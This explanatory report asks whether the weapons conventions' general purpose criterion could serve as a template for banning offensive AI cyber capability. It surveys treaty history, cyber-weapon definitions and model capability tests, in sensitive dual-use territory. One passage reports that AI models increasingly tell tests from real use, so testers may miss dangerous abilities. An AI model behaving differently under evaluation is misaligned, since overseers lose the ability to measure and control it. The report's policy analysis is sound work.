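# The general purpose criterion of the chemical and biological weapons conventions as a template for AI cyber capability

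## What the criterion says and the terms it needs

The general purpose criterion is the rule that separates weapons from ordinary materials in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Under this rule, a germ, toxin or poisonous chemical counts as a prohibited weapon unless it serves a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaties apply this test instead of banning a list of substances. The criterion's name is a specialists' term that appears in neither treaty. The rule is very widely accepted, with 183 states in the biological convention and 193 in the chemical one when Poli (2022) compared the two in *Chemical and Biological Weapons’ Disarmament*.

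Both treaties need such a rule because most of what they cover is dual-use, meaning usable for both peaceful and hostile ends. Vaccine makers grow pathogens, and waterworks store chlorine, which armies released as a poison gas in the First World War. Breaking into computers is also dual-use. Companies pay people to attack their networks to test whether they are safe, and those people work much as criminals do. AI models can now do a large part of this work. Someone drafting a ban on offensive AI cyber capability might therefore use the criterion as a template. The term here means an AI system's ability to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them or carry out intrusions, whoever directs it and for whatever reason.

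### Article I of the biological convention

Article I begins with a promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two classes of things. According to Tuzmukhamedov's 2021 legal note, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological … Weapons*, the first four words rule out reciprocity, so a state may not build biological weapons on the ground that an enemy has them.

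The list omits two verbs, "use" and "research". The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic group that works on these weapons, argues in its *Commentary to the Draft Convention* that omitting "use" is harmless, because a state cannot use what it may not make, acquire or keep, and because the convention leaves intact an older ban on use, the Geneva Protocol of 1925. On research, the *Commentary* cites a reading of the chemical convention in which "develop" means preparing for production, and a laboratory's equipment and methods are evidence of whether its work is research or development. Goldblat (1997) pointed out in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that this distinction is already blurry in biology, because a research facility can develop a warfare agent that others can then produce quickly. The distinction looks even blurrier for software, where a research result is often a working program.

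The first class of prohibited things consists of biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production". A toxin is a poison that a living thing makes, and the quoted words extend the class to toxins that chemists synthesise. The convention defines neither "agent" nor "toxin", which has helped it to last. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, conclude that it would cover pathogens designed with AI without any amendment. They also give an example of how the lack of definitions can leave the convention's scope unclear. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from aircraft, and states then disagreed over whether the convention covers insects. Denmark and the Netherlands said it does not.

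Under the criterion, the ban covers agents and toxins only if there is "no justification" for their type and quantity. Three kinds of purpose can justify them: prophylactic, protective and "other peaceful" ones. According to Goldblat, the negotiators understood prophylactic work to mean diagnosis, therapy and immunisation, and protective work to cover masks, filters, detectors and decontamination equipment. They did not count keeping a stock of germs to deter an enemy or retaliate as protective. "Other peaceful" purposes were never clearly defined.

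The second class is hardware, defined as "weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents" for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. This class has no exception for peaceful purposes because the test is what an item was designed to do. When Switzerland ratified the convention, it reserved the right to decide for itself which items fit the definition. The United States objected and read the clause as prohibiting an item if its design shows that it could have no other use, or if its makers intended it to be capable of the prohibited use. Goldblat comments that few items would meet either condition.

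During talks in the 1990s on a protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, one draft definition would have limited "hostile purposes" to harm that one state does to another. In *The Meaning of "Hostile Purposes" in the BWC*, Meselson (1999) replied that a state that makes a toxin to kill people in one of its own villages plainly has no peaceful purpose. He concluded that the phrase must also cover a government's acts against its own population.

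### Article II of the chemical convention

The chemical convention puts its definition in Article II, which the OPCW publishes in full. The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body that carries out inspections under the treaty. Paragraph 1 gives the term "chemical weapons" three parts:

- toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to make them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and then only if their types and quantities fit those purposes;
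- munitions and devices that someone has specifically designed to kill or harm by releasing those chemicals;
- equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions.

Each part is a weapon by itself. A state gains nothing by storing the chemical in one building and the empty shells in another.

Paragraph 2 defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. This covers a great many ordinary industrial products, which is tolerable because under paragraph 1 a toxic chemical is not a weapon if it has a permitted purpose. Without such a purpose it is a weapon, and The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 blog post, describes prohibition as the treaty's default.

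Paragraph 9 gives a closed list of those purposes. The first is peaceful activity such as industry, farming, research and medicine. The second is protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. The third is military activity that does not depend on poisoning as a method of warfare, such as using a toxic rocket fuel. The last is law enforcement, including riot control, which states have argued over ever since. The treaty calls all four "purposes not prohibited". This report uses "permitted purposes", which is shorter and fits both conventions.

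So a chemical has to pass two tests. The holder must intend it for a permitted purpose, and its type and amount must make sense for that purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* uses "general purpose criterion" for only the first test and calls the second the "principle of consistency". The broader usage, in which the criterion includes both tests, is more helpful to a drafter because the first test is easy to evade without the second.

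A waterworks may hold chlorine to disinfect drinking water. Chlorine is a toxic chemical under paragraph 2, so by default it would be a weapon. But the operator's purpose is peaceful, the job needs chlorine, and the tanks hold a few weeks' supply, so the chlorine passes both tests. If soldiers put some of it into a shell built to release gas, both the chlorine and the shell become chemical weapons, even though the chlorine is chemically unchanged.

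The second test matters in less obvious cases. An operator who claims a peaceful purpose still fails on quantity if the tanks hold fifty times what the plant could ever use, and fails on type if the store contains the nerve agent sarin, which is not used to disinfect water.

### Justification and intention

The two conventions word the purpose test differently. Under the chemical convention, the test depends on what the holder intends. The biological convention does not use the word "intended", and its test is whether there is a justification for that type of agent in that quantity.

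Commentators tend to treat the biological convention's test of justification as a test of intent. Bijl and colleagues call the definition "intent-based" and see the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the treaty's critical weakness. *The BWC Gray Area* (2015), a journal article on the same definition, likewise treats the exception as a matter of the actor's intent and objects that no objective test for it exists. They have a point, because judging a justification requires some idea of what the agent is for. But proving intent means establishing something about the holder's mind, whereas an accuser trying to show a lack of justification can start from the type and quantity of toxin held and the absence of any vaccine project or experiment that would need it. A holder with no hostile plan could fail that test. Bijl and colleagues propose to remedy the weakness by grading laboratories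 on visible things such as containment and record-keeping, which is closer to demanding a justification than to proving intent.

British criminal law uses the biological convention's wording, and prosecutors applied it in a 2015 case. Police arrested a 16-year-old boy in the Manchester area over an attempt to buy 10 milligrams of abrin, a toxin from the seeds of the rosary pea, on the dark web. According to Arms Control Law's *On suicide, riot control and ‘other peaceful purposes’ under the BTWC* (2015), prosecutors charged him with trying to acquire a toxin of a type and in a quantity that had no justification. A charge in that form rests on the substance and the amount, and does not depend on naming an intended victim.

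The treaties differ less in practice than their wording suggests, because the chemical convention's second test also covers types and amounts. The biological convention's wording also leaves a gap, since states have never agreed how much of an agent each permitted purpose requires, and the convention does not oblige them to declare what they hold. Goldblat concluded that a required justification is a weak safeguard if states do not have to present it to anyone. Adding numerical limits might not solve the problem, however. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, which deals with crimes by individuals, argues against any minimum quantity because it would protect people who deliberately stay just below it.

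### What the schedules are for

The chemical convention's Annex on Chemicals lists toxic chemicals and precursors in three schedules. These determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors routinely check. The annex states that "these Schedules do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", though people often mistake them for the ban. This wording appears in the OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated edition for non-chemists.

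The guidelines sort chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their commercial use. Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as sarin and ricin, that have little or no permitted use and have either a record as weapons or a high potential to become weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, that industry may produce in bulk. Many entries describe a whole chemical family, so a small change to a molecule does not necessarily take it off the list.

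Chlorine is on none of the three schedules. World production exceeds 55 million tonnes a year, which The Trench argues is too much for any inspection scheme to handle, and nobody negotiating the treaty expected chlorine to return as a weapon. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* acknowledges that it did. The ban already covered this use because it applies whether or not a chemical is on a schedule. The treaty does not provide for routine inspection of chlorine. Instead, it requires national governments to restrict all toxic chemicals to permitted purposes and make violations a crime.

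The chemical convention's most useful drafting choice is probably to separate the ban from the lists of chemicals, called schedules. This keeps the ban broad while inspectors concentrate on a manageable set of chemicals. It also leaves room for argument. According to The Trench, Russia tends to stress the schedules over the criterion, which has shaped its position on chlorine.

### From chemicals to code

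Applying the criterion to computers requires a few more terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A payload is the code that produces the attacker's intended effect once inside a system. Roguski (2021), in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, adds a "propagation method", the route by which the code reaches its target. Stuxnet, malware that attacked the Natanz nuclear facility in Iran, travelled the last part of its route on an employee's USB drive, and its payload changed how the infected computers controlled other equipment. Other payloads copy files for a spy, or encrypt and destroy them.

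These parts match the chemical ones only loosely, with the exploit as the toxic chemical and the payload as the shell. Roguski argues that the exploit does not determine whether something is a cyber weapon, since police and intelligence services also rely on exploits to get into systems. Defenders use them too, in authorised testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find and fix its weaknesses. A tester's exploit can be identical to a thief's. The payload is better evidence of purpose, but a program that copies files out of a network could belong to a spy or to a tester showing a client that the theft is possible.

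With AI, a rule would have to govern the system that writes exploits rather than the exploits themselves. The core of such a system is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor customers' requests and refuse some of them. It loses that control if it releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

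These systems have improved quickly. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools to assist their cyber operations. By then, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The report also warned that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. This matters to anyone drafting a rule about capability, because the rule depends on someone being able to measure that capability.

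Could a treaty govern what AI models can do by treating every offensive AI cyber capability as a prohibited weapon unless it serves a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose?

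## Choosing a purpose over a list

The drafter of a ban must first choose between naming forbidden items and forbidding a purpose. A list is easier to obey and enforce because anyone can check whether an item is on it. A ban on a purpose also covers items that nobody has invented yet, but someone has to judge what each holder is doing with an item. Diplomats who wanted to control poison gas after the First World War began by naming items, and they took about a decade to learn why that did not work.

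### The 1925 attempt to ban exports

At a 1922 naval conference in Washington that also discussed gas, a subcommittee of experts gave an early warning about trying to control gases individually. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the subcommittee reported that industry used several war gases so heavily in peacetime that no government could restrict the manufacture of any particular one. Most of its members thought limits on quantity were impractical too.

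In May 1925 the League of Nations opened a conference in Geneva on the international arms trade. The draft treaty covered only conventional weapons. Theodore Burton, who led the American delegation, proposed adding a ban on exporting poisonous gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". According to Zanders's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Burton saw two difficulties from the start. The ban would have to distinguish war gases from industrial gases, and countries that could not make gas would lose their supply while the producers kept theirs.

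A committee of military experts consulted chemists on how to distinguish war chemicals from civilian ones. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) reproduces the report of the committee's rapporteur, the Italian general De Marinis, who told the conference that all the materials needed for chemical warfare were "in everyday use in peace industries". A French professor had advised that making medicines differed very little from making war gases. An American chemist had warned that a factory could switch to war production "almost overnight". Farmers were already using some chemicals that factories had first made purely for the war. The committee concluded that a trade ban was impracticable in most cases and would be useless against any country with a large chemical industry. The French delegate thought that states could at best ban the export of certain gas-filled shells.

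Burton's wording already referred to purpose, so putting a purpose into the text is clearly not enough. His wording applied the purpose test at export, but the buyer decides later, in another country, what to do with the chemical. Zanders (1996), in *The CWC in the Context of the 1925 Geneva Debates*, writes that the export ban was impractical because no one could verify that end use. The delegates concluded that controls on materials would achieve little until states had agreed not to use the weapons, so they gave up the export ban and signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of gas and germs in war.

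The objection about unequal supply would come up again with AI because few countries can train the most capable models. A treaty that only stopped those countries from exporting models would let them keep a capability that other countries lacked. The smaller states in Geneva rejected that kind of arrangement.

### What the experts found in 1932

The League tried again at a general disarmament conference that opened in 1932. In a questionnaire, the conference's steering body asked a Special Committee of experts from ten states whether states could ban things useful only for chemical warfare, and whether they could ban things that also had peaceful uses. The committee's answers appear in the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932).

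The committee found very little that was useful only for chemical warfare. Gas shells hardly differed from ordinary ones and could equally well hold smoke. Any gun or aeroplane could deliver gas, and the equipment for releasing it in clouds was also used for smoke screens and for treating diseased trees. The only chemicals the committee could name with no use outside chemical warfare were mustard gas and some arsenic compounds.

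It thought a complete list of such chemicals would be very difficult to draw up, and that any list "would very soon require to be amended". Ordinary research would discover new poisons that the list lacked. It would also find peaceful uses for poisons already on the list, so the list would get in the way of legitimate work. The second prediction came true within about ten years. In the 1940s doctors began to treat cancers of the lymph system with a nitrogen mustard, a close relative of mustard gas. It is still used as a medicine, although it is now in Schedule 1 of the chemical convention, among the most tightly controlled chemicals.

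The committee thought that even an accurate list would have achieved little. Any country with a chemical industry could make mustard gas quickly from common ingredients, so a ban would delay its use in a war but not prevent it. The ban also could not be total, because researchers needed small amounts to test masks and other protection.

The committee flatly rejected a ban on holding chemicals that also had peaceful uses. If the ban applied only to armies, an army could seize industry's stocks on the day it decided to attack, and a ban that applied to everyone would do "irreparable damage" to the chemical industry.

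The committee declined to list harmless types of tear gas because it could not promise that they were harmless in all conditions. It suggested instead that each state report which substances its police meant to use, and the type and number of devices. An international commission would then judge whether the amounts were out of proportion to what the police needed. This comes close to the later test of type and quantity, but the committee proposed it only for the police. It rejected a general ban based on intention alone because it thought nobody could prove intention.

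These findings apply fairly well to software. Few exploits are useful only to attackers, because people who repair a flaw often need a working exploit to confirm that the repair holds. AI models that find flaws are likewise rarely useful only to attackers. A list of forbidden exploits would go out of date for both of the committee's reasons, and also because of a problem chemists never faced. An exploit stops working once the software maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix.

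### From the 1933 draft to the two conventions

In March 1933 the British government proposed a complete treaty to the conference, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933). It set numerical limits on conventional weapons. No tank could weigh more than 16 tons, no new mobile gun could have a calibre above 105 millimetres, and Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States could each have up to 500 military aircraft.

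Chemical weapons needed a different method. Slides published by The Trench (2018) quote part of Article 52 of the conference's draft treaty, which prohibited making, trading or possessing substances "exclusively suited to chemical or incendiary warfare". The article exempted the quantities needed for protective experiments, therapeutic research and laboratory work, and required states to report those quantities to a disarmament commission. So the draft already had a general prohibition, a few exempted purposes and a link between purpose and amount. According to The Trench, the general purpose criterion first appeared in full in this draft. The conference broke up in 1934 without adopting it.

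That clause of Article 52 still depended on there being substances with no peaceful use, and the experts had just found almost none. Later drafters dropped this condition. When West Germany promised its allies in 1954 not to make chemical or biological weapons, the definitions excluded quantities that did not exceed peaceful civilian needs. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applied the same idea to every biological agent and toxin, and it contains no list of agents.

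The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combined a purpose-based ban with three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which also serve as the basis for trade controls. Zanders argued in 1996 that a global ban on the weapon makes the lists workable. States no longer have to settle how threatening a compound is in itself, because they can ask whether an activity is permitted.

### Novichok agents and the schedules

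Soviet chemists secretly developed the Novichok nerve agents late in the Cold War. The chemical convention's schedules did not list them when states signed it in 1993, and still did not in March 2018, when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. A local woman who later came into contact with the poison died.

The agent was illegal even though the schedules did not list it. Its holders intended to use it for murder, so it was a chemical weapon from the moment they had it. But nobody had to declare it as a scheduled chemical, and inspectors did not look for it during routine inspections.

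In November 2019 the member states agreed to add Novichok agents and a related group of nerve agents to Schedule 1, the first additions since the treaty was signed. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found that his samples contained a nerve agent structurally similar to two of the new entries but not on any schedule. The ban still applied to this agent, although the list had gone out of date again within three months.

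Amending a list also shows the world what to look for, a drawback the 1932 committee did not mention. Governments had kept quiet about Novichok agents for years, partly for that reason. A public list of the most dangerous unrepaired software flaws would be worse, because attackers could use it to find and exploit each flaw until a fix was available.

### Molecules that a computer proposes

In 2022 Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported an experiment at a small American drug-discovery company. For a conference on new technology and weapons, they took a model that helped to design medicines and had it look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it generated about 40,000. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new molecules that the model predicted to be at least as poisonous.

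These were predictions, and the researchers made none of the molecules. A predicted poison may turn out to be unstable, impossible to make or much weaker than expected. Still, the experiment showed how inadequate a list of individual chemicals would be. Officials needed more than two years to add a few entries after Salisbury, while the model produced tens of thousands of candidates in an afternoon. The schedules partly address this by listing whole families of chemicals, but a designer can look outside those families too. The criterion needs no amendment because it already treats any of the 40,000 as a chemical weapon if someone makes it in order to poison people.

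The criterion does not cover the design software as easily, since a model or a file of molecular structures is not a toxic chemical. This may not matter much for chemistry, because someone still has to make the poison before anyone gets hurt, and the ban applies at that point. But an AI model that writes exploits produces something ready to use, so a cyber treaty that covered only the finished exploit would apply very late.

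*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of an OPCW working group, concludes that AI tools that speed up legitimate chemistry could also reduce the skill and time needed to design toxic chemicals. Thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal yet fall outside current controls. The group was also concerned that software for planning how to make a molecule could find routes to a known agent that use only unscheduled chemicals, which would create "blind spots" for inspectors.

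Remote laboratories add to the problem because a customer can send instructions over the internet to an automated laboratory that does the work. Someone who combines such a service with design software may never buy or handle the ingredients themselves. The group noted that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment would then give only partial information.

Three of the group's 16 recommendations amount to better lists. It proposed that the OPCW use AI to map the chemicals around known agents and the unscheduled routes to them, keep a register of companies that sell design software, and draw up signs of misuse for national authorities. The group regards the list of signs as a "living resource" that needs regular revision. One proposed sign is that someone acquires or makes a toxic chemical, or a new relative of one, "without legitimate context". This is close to the general purpose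 criterion because it covers unlisted chemicals and depends on the circumstances. The group also acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it thought the organisation could contribute to technical standards.

### How AI rules draw the line

Current AI rules use three main criteria: the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, and what people use it for. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes all three.

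The EU AI Act's computing threshold applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Neither threshold marks a technical point at which models become dangerous.

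A computing threshold probably goes out of date fastest of the three. Developers keep getting the same ability from less computation, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. They can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the computation used in training. As methods improve, dangerous models fall below the threshold while large but harmless ones stay above it. The 1932 committee expected the same two faults in a list of poisons. The Act's drafters foresaw this and gave the Commission the power to change the number.

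Capability tests are more reliable than computing thresholds because they measure the abilities that worry regulators, however cheaply a model was trained. The Act requires developers of models above its computing threshold to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and several large AI companies have policies that tie their safeguards to test results. The OPCW group discussed a similar proposal for developers of biological models to run "red-flag" tests for dangerous abilities before release.

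Tests of hacking ability need frequent replacement. Regulators learn nothing from a test that every new model passes, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. A high score also doesn't show what purpose a model will serve, and the model that scores highest may be the one that a hospital's security team most needs.

Article 5 of the Act defines its prohibitions by use. For example, it bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer breaks the law by using such software to watch for boredom, but may be allowed to use the same software to detect that a driver is falling asleep. This is recognisably the reasoning of the chemical convention, and it still applies as the technology improves.

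Under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, a use is allowed unless the article names it, so a new kind of abuse stays outside the ban until legislators add it. The Act requires the Commission to review the article every year for this reason. The weapons conventions instead prohibit an agent unless it has a permitted purpose. Article 5 is therefore also a list, although a list of uses goes out of date more slowly than a list of products. The article would be of little direct help with offensive AI cyber capability, because none of its bans concerns breaking into computers and the Act does not apply to systems that serve only military or national security purposes.

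### What lists do better

The strongest reason for having a list is that people should be able to know before they act whether they are committing a crime. Take a security researcher who wants to publish an exploit so that others can check their own systems. With a list, the researcher can look up whether publication is allowed, but under a purpose test the answer depends on how a prosecutor, perhaps in another country, later interprets the researcher's reasons. Some researchers would keep quiet to be safe, and the flaws they had found would go unfixed for longer.

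Lists are also much easier to check. A customs officer can compare a label with a schedule, and a company can program its ordering system to stop a sale. The OPCW group considered several measures for sellers of design software, including filters that block requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals. Such a filter has to be programmed with what to look for. It can be used to identify a molecule, but not to determine reliably whether the customer plans to study poisons or to poison someone. States have also tried lists for software, in export controls on intrusion tools.

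A purpose criterion is also harder to apply when governments distrust each other. Zanders pointed out in 1996 that judgements about threats are always partly political, so the same sale can look harmless between one pair of countries and alarming between another. Anyone who can see the records can check whether a model's training passed 10^25 operations, but governments will rarely take a rival's word that its hacking model is for defence.

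That certainty also helps people evade the rule, because they know exactly where the limit is. A developer can avoid the computing threshold by using slightly less computing power to train a model.

The advantages of a list matter most for deciding whom to question, and much less for deciding what to forbid. The 1932 committee suggested that nobody should make mustard gas without government permission, even though it had little faith in a ban. The AI Act's threshold works similarly, because the developer of a model above it may still argue that the model does not pose the risks the Act presumes. A cyber treaty could likewise require holders of a few listed kinds of model to report them and explain what they are for, while basing the ban itself on purpose. An outdated list would then not make any weapon lawful, but inspectors would still tend to miss whatever was not on it, as they did with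 Novichok.

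## Deciding what the ban would cover

A purpose test needs something to apply to. The chemical convention applies its test to toxic chemicals, which it identifies by their "chemical action on life processes". A chemist can establish that physical property without knowing who owns the sample or what they want it for.

The object of a ban, meaning the things it covers, can be very broad. Chlorine and thousands of other industrial chemicals are toxic but remain lawful for peaceful purposes. So the object of a ban on offensive AI cyber capability does not have to be something that only attackers possess. But an official should be able to recognise it before knowing its use, and it should exclude most of what people do with computers.

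### Why harmful code is hard to recognise

Lin's *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* describes cyber weapons as software designed to have negative effects on someone's computers or the information in them. For example, data may change unexpectedly, a service may stop working, or a secret may get out. Whether such an effect is negative depends on whether the owner wanted it, so harmfulness is not a property of code in the way that toxicity is a property of sarin.

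Whether a program does harm often depends on whether the computer's owner agreed to what it does, whereas sarin poisons people regardless of consent. A program that erases a disk works the same way on an old office computer being scrapped as on a hospital's server. Encryption protects the files on a stolen laptop, and ransomware uses it to lock a company out of its own files. In 2012, the malware Shamoon used a commercial disk driver to wipe about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco.

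Code is also so widespread that a ban on "software that can delete or alter data" would cover every operating system and word processor. Lin thinks it makes little sense to treat information technology as a whole as dual-use, and points out that it includes pencils and walkie-talkies. Criminals use both, but few people worry about that.

Reinhold and Reuter (2022), in *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, add that AI is technically just more software, so arms controllers have nothing to count and very little to measure against a limit. They are probably right about counting, but testers can measure what an AI system can do, and that may be the closest equivalent to toxicity available to a drafter.

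### Published definitions of a cyber weapon

The best-known definition comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of experts' account of how international law applies to cyber operations. It defines cyber weapons as those "used, designed, or intended to be used to cause" injury or death to people, or damage to or destruction of objects (quoted in Biller and Schmitt, *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations*, 2019). The experts agreed that a loss of function counts as damage if someone has to replace parts or reinstall the system, but could not agree on much beyond that. According to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age*, lawyers at CyCon, a conference on cyber conflict, were still arguing in 2026 about how serious an operation must be to count as an attack.

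Tsagourias and Biggio (2022), in *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons*, argue that the manual's definition is too narrow because it would cover Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges, but not Shamoon, which they say only deleted data. In Lin's account, however, Shamoon also wiped the computers' operating systems, so someone had to reinstall them, and that would meet the manual's test. Tsagourias and Biggio's general point still holds, because an attack on data alone can stop a hospital from working. Their definition adds tools that "capture or neutralise" objects or that incapacitate people or objects.

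Herr and Rosenzweig (2015), in *Cyber Weapons and Export Control*, object to any definition of a cyber weapon that depends on use, because governments have to decide about making, selling and storing a tool before anyone uses it. They divide malware into a propagation method, an exploit and a payload, and count it as a weapon only if it has all three and the payload is destructive. They treat deleting data as destructive. They exclude espionage because, they argue, copying files with software is no more the use of a weapon than stealing paper files is.

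The definitions give different answers for four familiar kinds of attack:

| Definition | Stuxnet | Shamoon | Flood of traffic that blocks a website | Program that only copies secret files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | Yes | Disputed | Probably not | No |
| Herr and Rosenzweig | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, as it may need no exploit | No |
| Tsagourias and Biggio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
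| Lin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Biller and Schmitt reject all of these and argue that code is never a weapon, although Schmitt had edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* two years earlier. They surveyed how weapons do damage, from clubs to radiation, and concluded that a weapon always harms its target directly. In their view, code is only a message, and the computer that receives it does the damage. They compare code to the words of an air traffic controller who gives a pilot a false altitude, which nobody would call a weapon even if the pilot then flies into the ground.

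They contrast code with a biological virus, which in their view needs no action by the body it attacks. This is doubtful, since a virus multiplies by getting the body's own cells to read its genes and build copies. A treaty can define its own terms, so their argument matters more as a sign that the law of war has no agreed definition of what a ban would cover. Some armed forces also seem reluctant to use the word "weapon". The US Air Force and the British defence ministry generally write of cyber "capabilities" instead.

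The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* recommends regulating behaviour and outcomes instead of technologies, partly because many tools become weapons only when someone uses them in a particular way. That would avoid having to define which technologies are banned. But a rule about behaviour does not stop anyone from building or storing the means of attack, which is most of what the two conventions forbid.

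### Exploits and malware

Exploit code is probably the closest cyber equivalent of a toxic chemical. An expert can run it against a copy of the vulnerable software and see whether it works, without knowing who wrote it or why. But the result depends on the target, since an exploit for one version of a program may not work on the next.

The category's boundaries are also unclear. Herr and Rosenzweig describe how Stuxnet spread partly by sending a specially formatted request to a Windows printing service. The Love Letter virus of 2000 relied on Windows hiding file extensions, which was a design choice rather than a flaw.

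A ban on exploits would cover the stockpiles of criminals and intelligence services, but also the exploits that defenders need for authorised testing and checking fixes, and the demonstrations that researchers attach to bug reports. Herr and Rosenzweig call exploits "the ultimate dual use good" and think nobody can tell a malicious one from a legitimate one until someone combines it with a payload or a propagation method. They would not control propagation methods as goods, because these range from networks of hijacked computers to the Windows update service.

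It is easier to tell what specialised malware is for. Herr and Rosenzweig argue that destructive payloads have no legitimate commercial use, because testers stop short of damaging a client's systems. A ban on such payloads would therefore affect little ordinary work, though it would still need an exception for research. For example, their paper describes a test at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government site, in which code made a multi-ton generator shake until it destroyed itself. The test showed that attackers could do the same to a power grid, which grid operators needed to know.

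Reinhold and Reuter (2021) propose classifying malware by indicators that an analyst can measure before anyone uses it. This would work well for Stuxnet, which activated only when it found a particular Siemens control system. Other malware would be harder to classify this way. Lin notes that attackers can update a payload remotely after the break-in, and that a person who has gained access can carry out the payload's functions by hand.

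Attackers did something like this in 2015, when they struck Ukraine's power grid by taking live control of the software that ran its substations. An AI agent could do the same with ordinary administrator's commands and leave no destructive program for a ban to cover. Tsagourias and Biggio think it is extremely difficult to separate the parts of a cyber weapon. That seems too pessimistic for finished malware, since analysts took Stuxnet apart in great detail. They are more likely to be right about an agent that decides each step as it goes.

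### The control on intrusion software

States have already tried a technical definition. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates the export controls of 42 states on arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to those controls, after companies sold such tools to governments with a history of human rights abuses, such as Libya's. The definition covered software specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and to extract data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

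That describes government spyware, but also many exploits. The states controlled the tools for generating, operating and delivering intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also controlled the technology for developing it, so a researcher who explained a new exploit to a colleague abroad might have needed an export licence.

The European Union adopted the text unchanged in October 2014. In the United States, the proposed rule drew more than 264 comments, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute warned of a "chilling effect" on research, according to *Arms Control 2.0* (Mulbry, 2021). The US government went back to its partners to renegotiate. *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (Grooten, 2017) reported that the revised text was meant to exempt people who report security flaws and people who shut down networks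 of hijacked computers. The United States did not bring its own version into force until 2022.

The states kept their technical definition and fixed it by exempting certain purposes, which moved it somewhat closer to the general purpose criterion. Mulbry draws a different lesson and wants control lists to name particular types of software so that every country applies them the same way, but such a list would become outdated like the others.

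The phrase "specially designed" would create a new problem when applied to AI. A control on tools specially designed to generate intrusion software would probably not cover a general-purpose model that can write exploits, because its developers did not design it specially for that purpose.

### Models and the software around them

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. A ban on models fine-tuned for attack would cover the custom models of armies and criminal groups. It would also cover models that companies adapt for defenders, who need to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 OpenAI announced one such model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with far fewer limits on access than Anthropic had placed on its Mythos model, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos*. Testing a model may not show whether it is meant for attack or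 defense, because training on attacks improves it for both, so its developer's records would be more helpful.

With a general-purpose model, there may be no special training to look for. GGI, an alliance of professional firms, points out that Anthropic describes Mythos as general-purpose. Yet in spring 2026 Mythos was the only model that had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the UK's AI Security Institute uses as a test. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* gives its average as 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

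A ban on models with such abilities would therefore cover tools that programmers use every day. But the ability is a better basis for the ban than the developer's description of the model, because a tester can recognise the ability without asking what anyone plans to do with the model.

A model alone only produces text. Agent software passes that text to other programs as commands, returns the results and lets the model try again. A ban on this software would cover coding assistants and office automation as well as frameworks built to direct attacks, because they all work in the same way. Nobody could tell an attack framework from the other products by inspecting it, unless it included special attack tools. Agent software still affects what a test measures, because the same model gets further with better tools. A treaty would make more sense if it covered the model and its agent software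 together, as the holder runs them.

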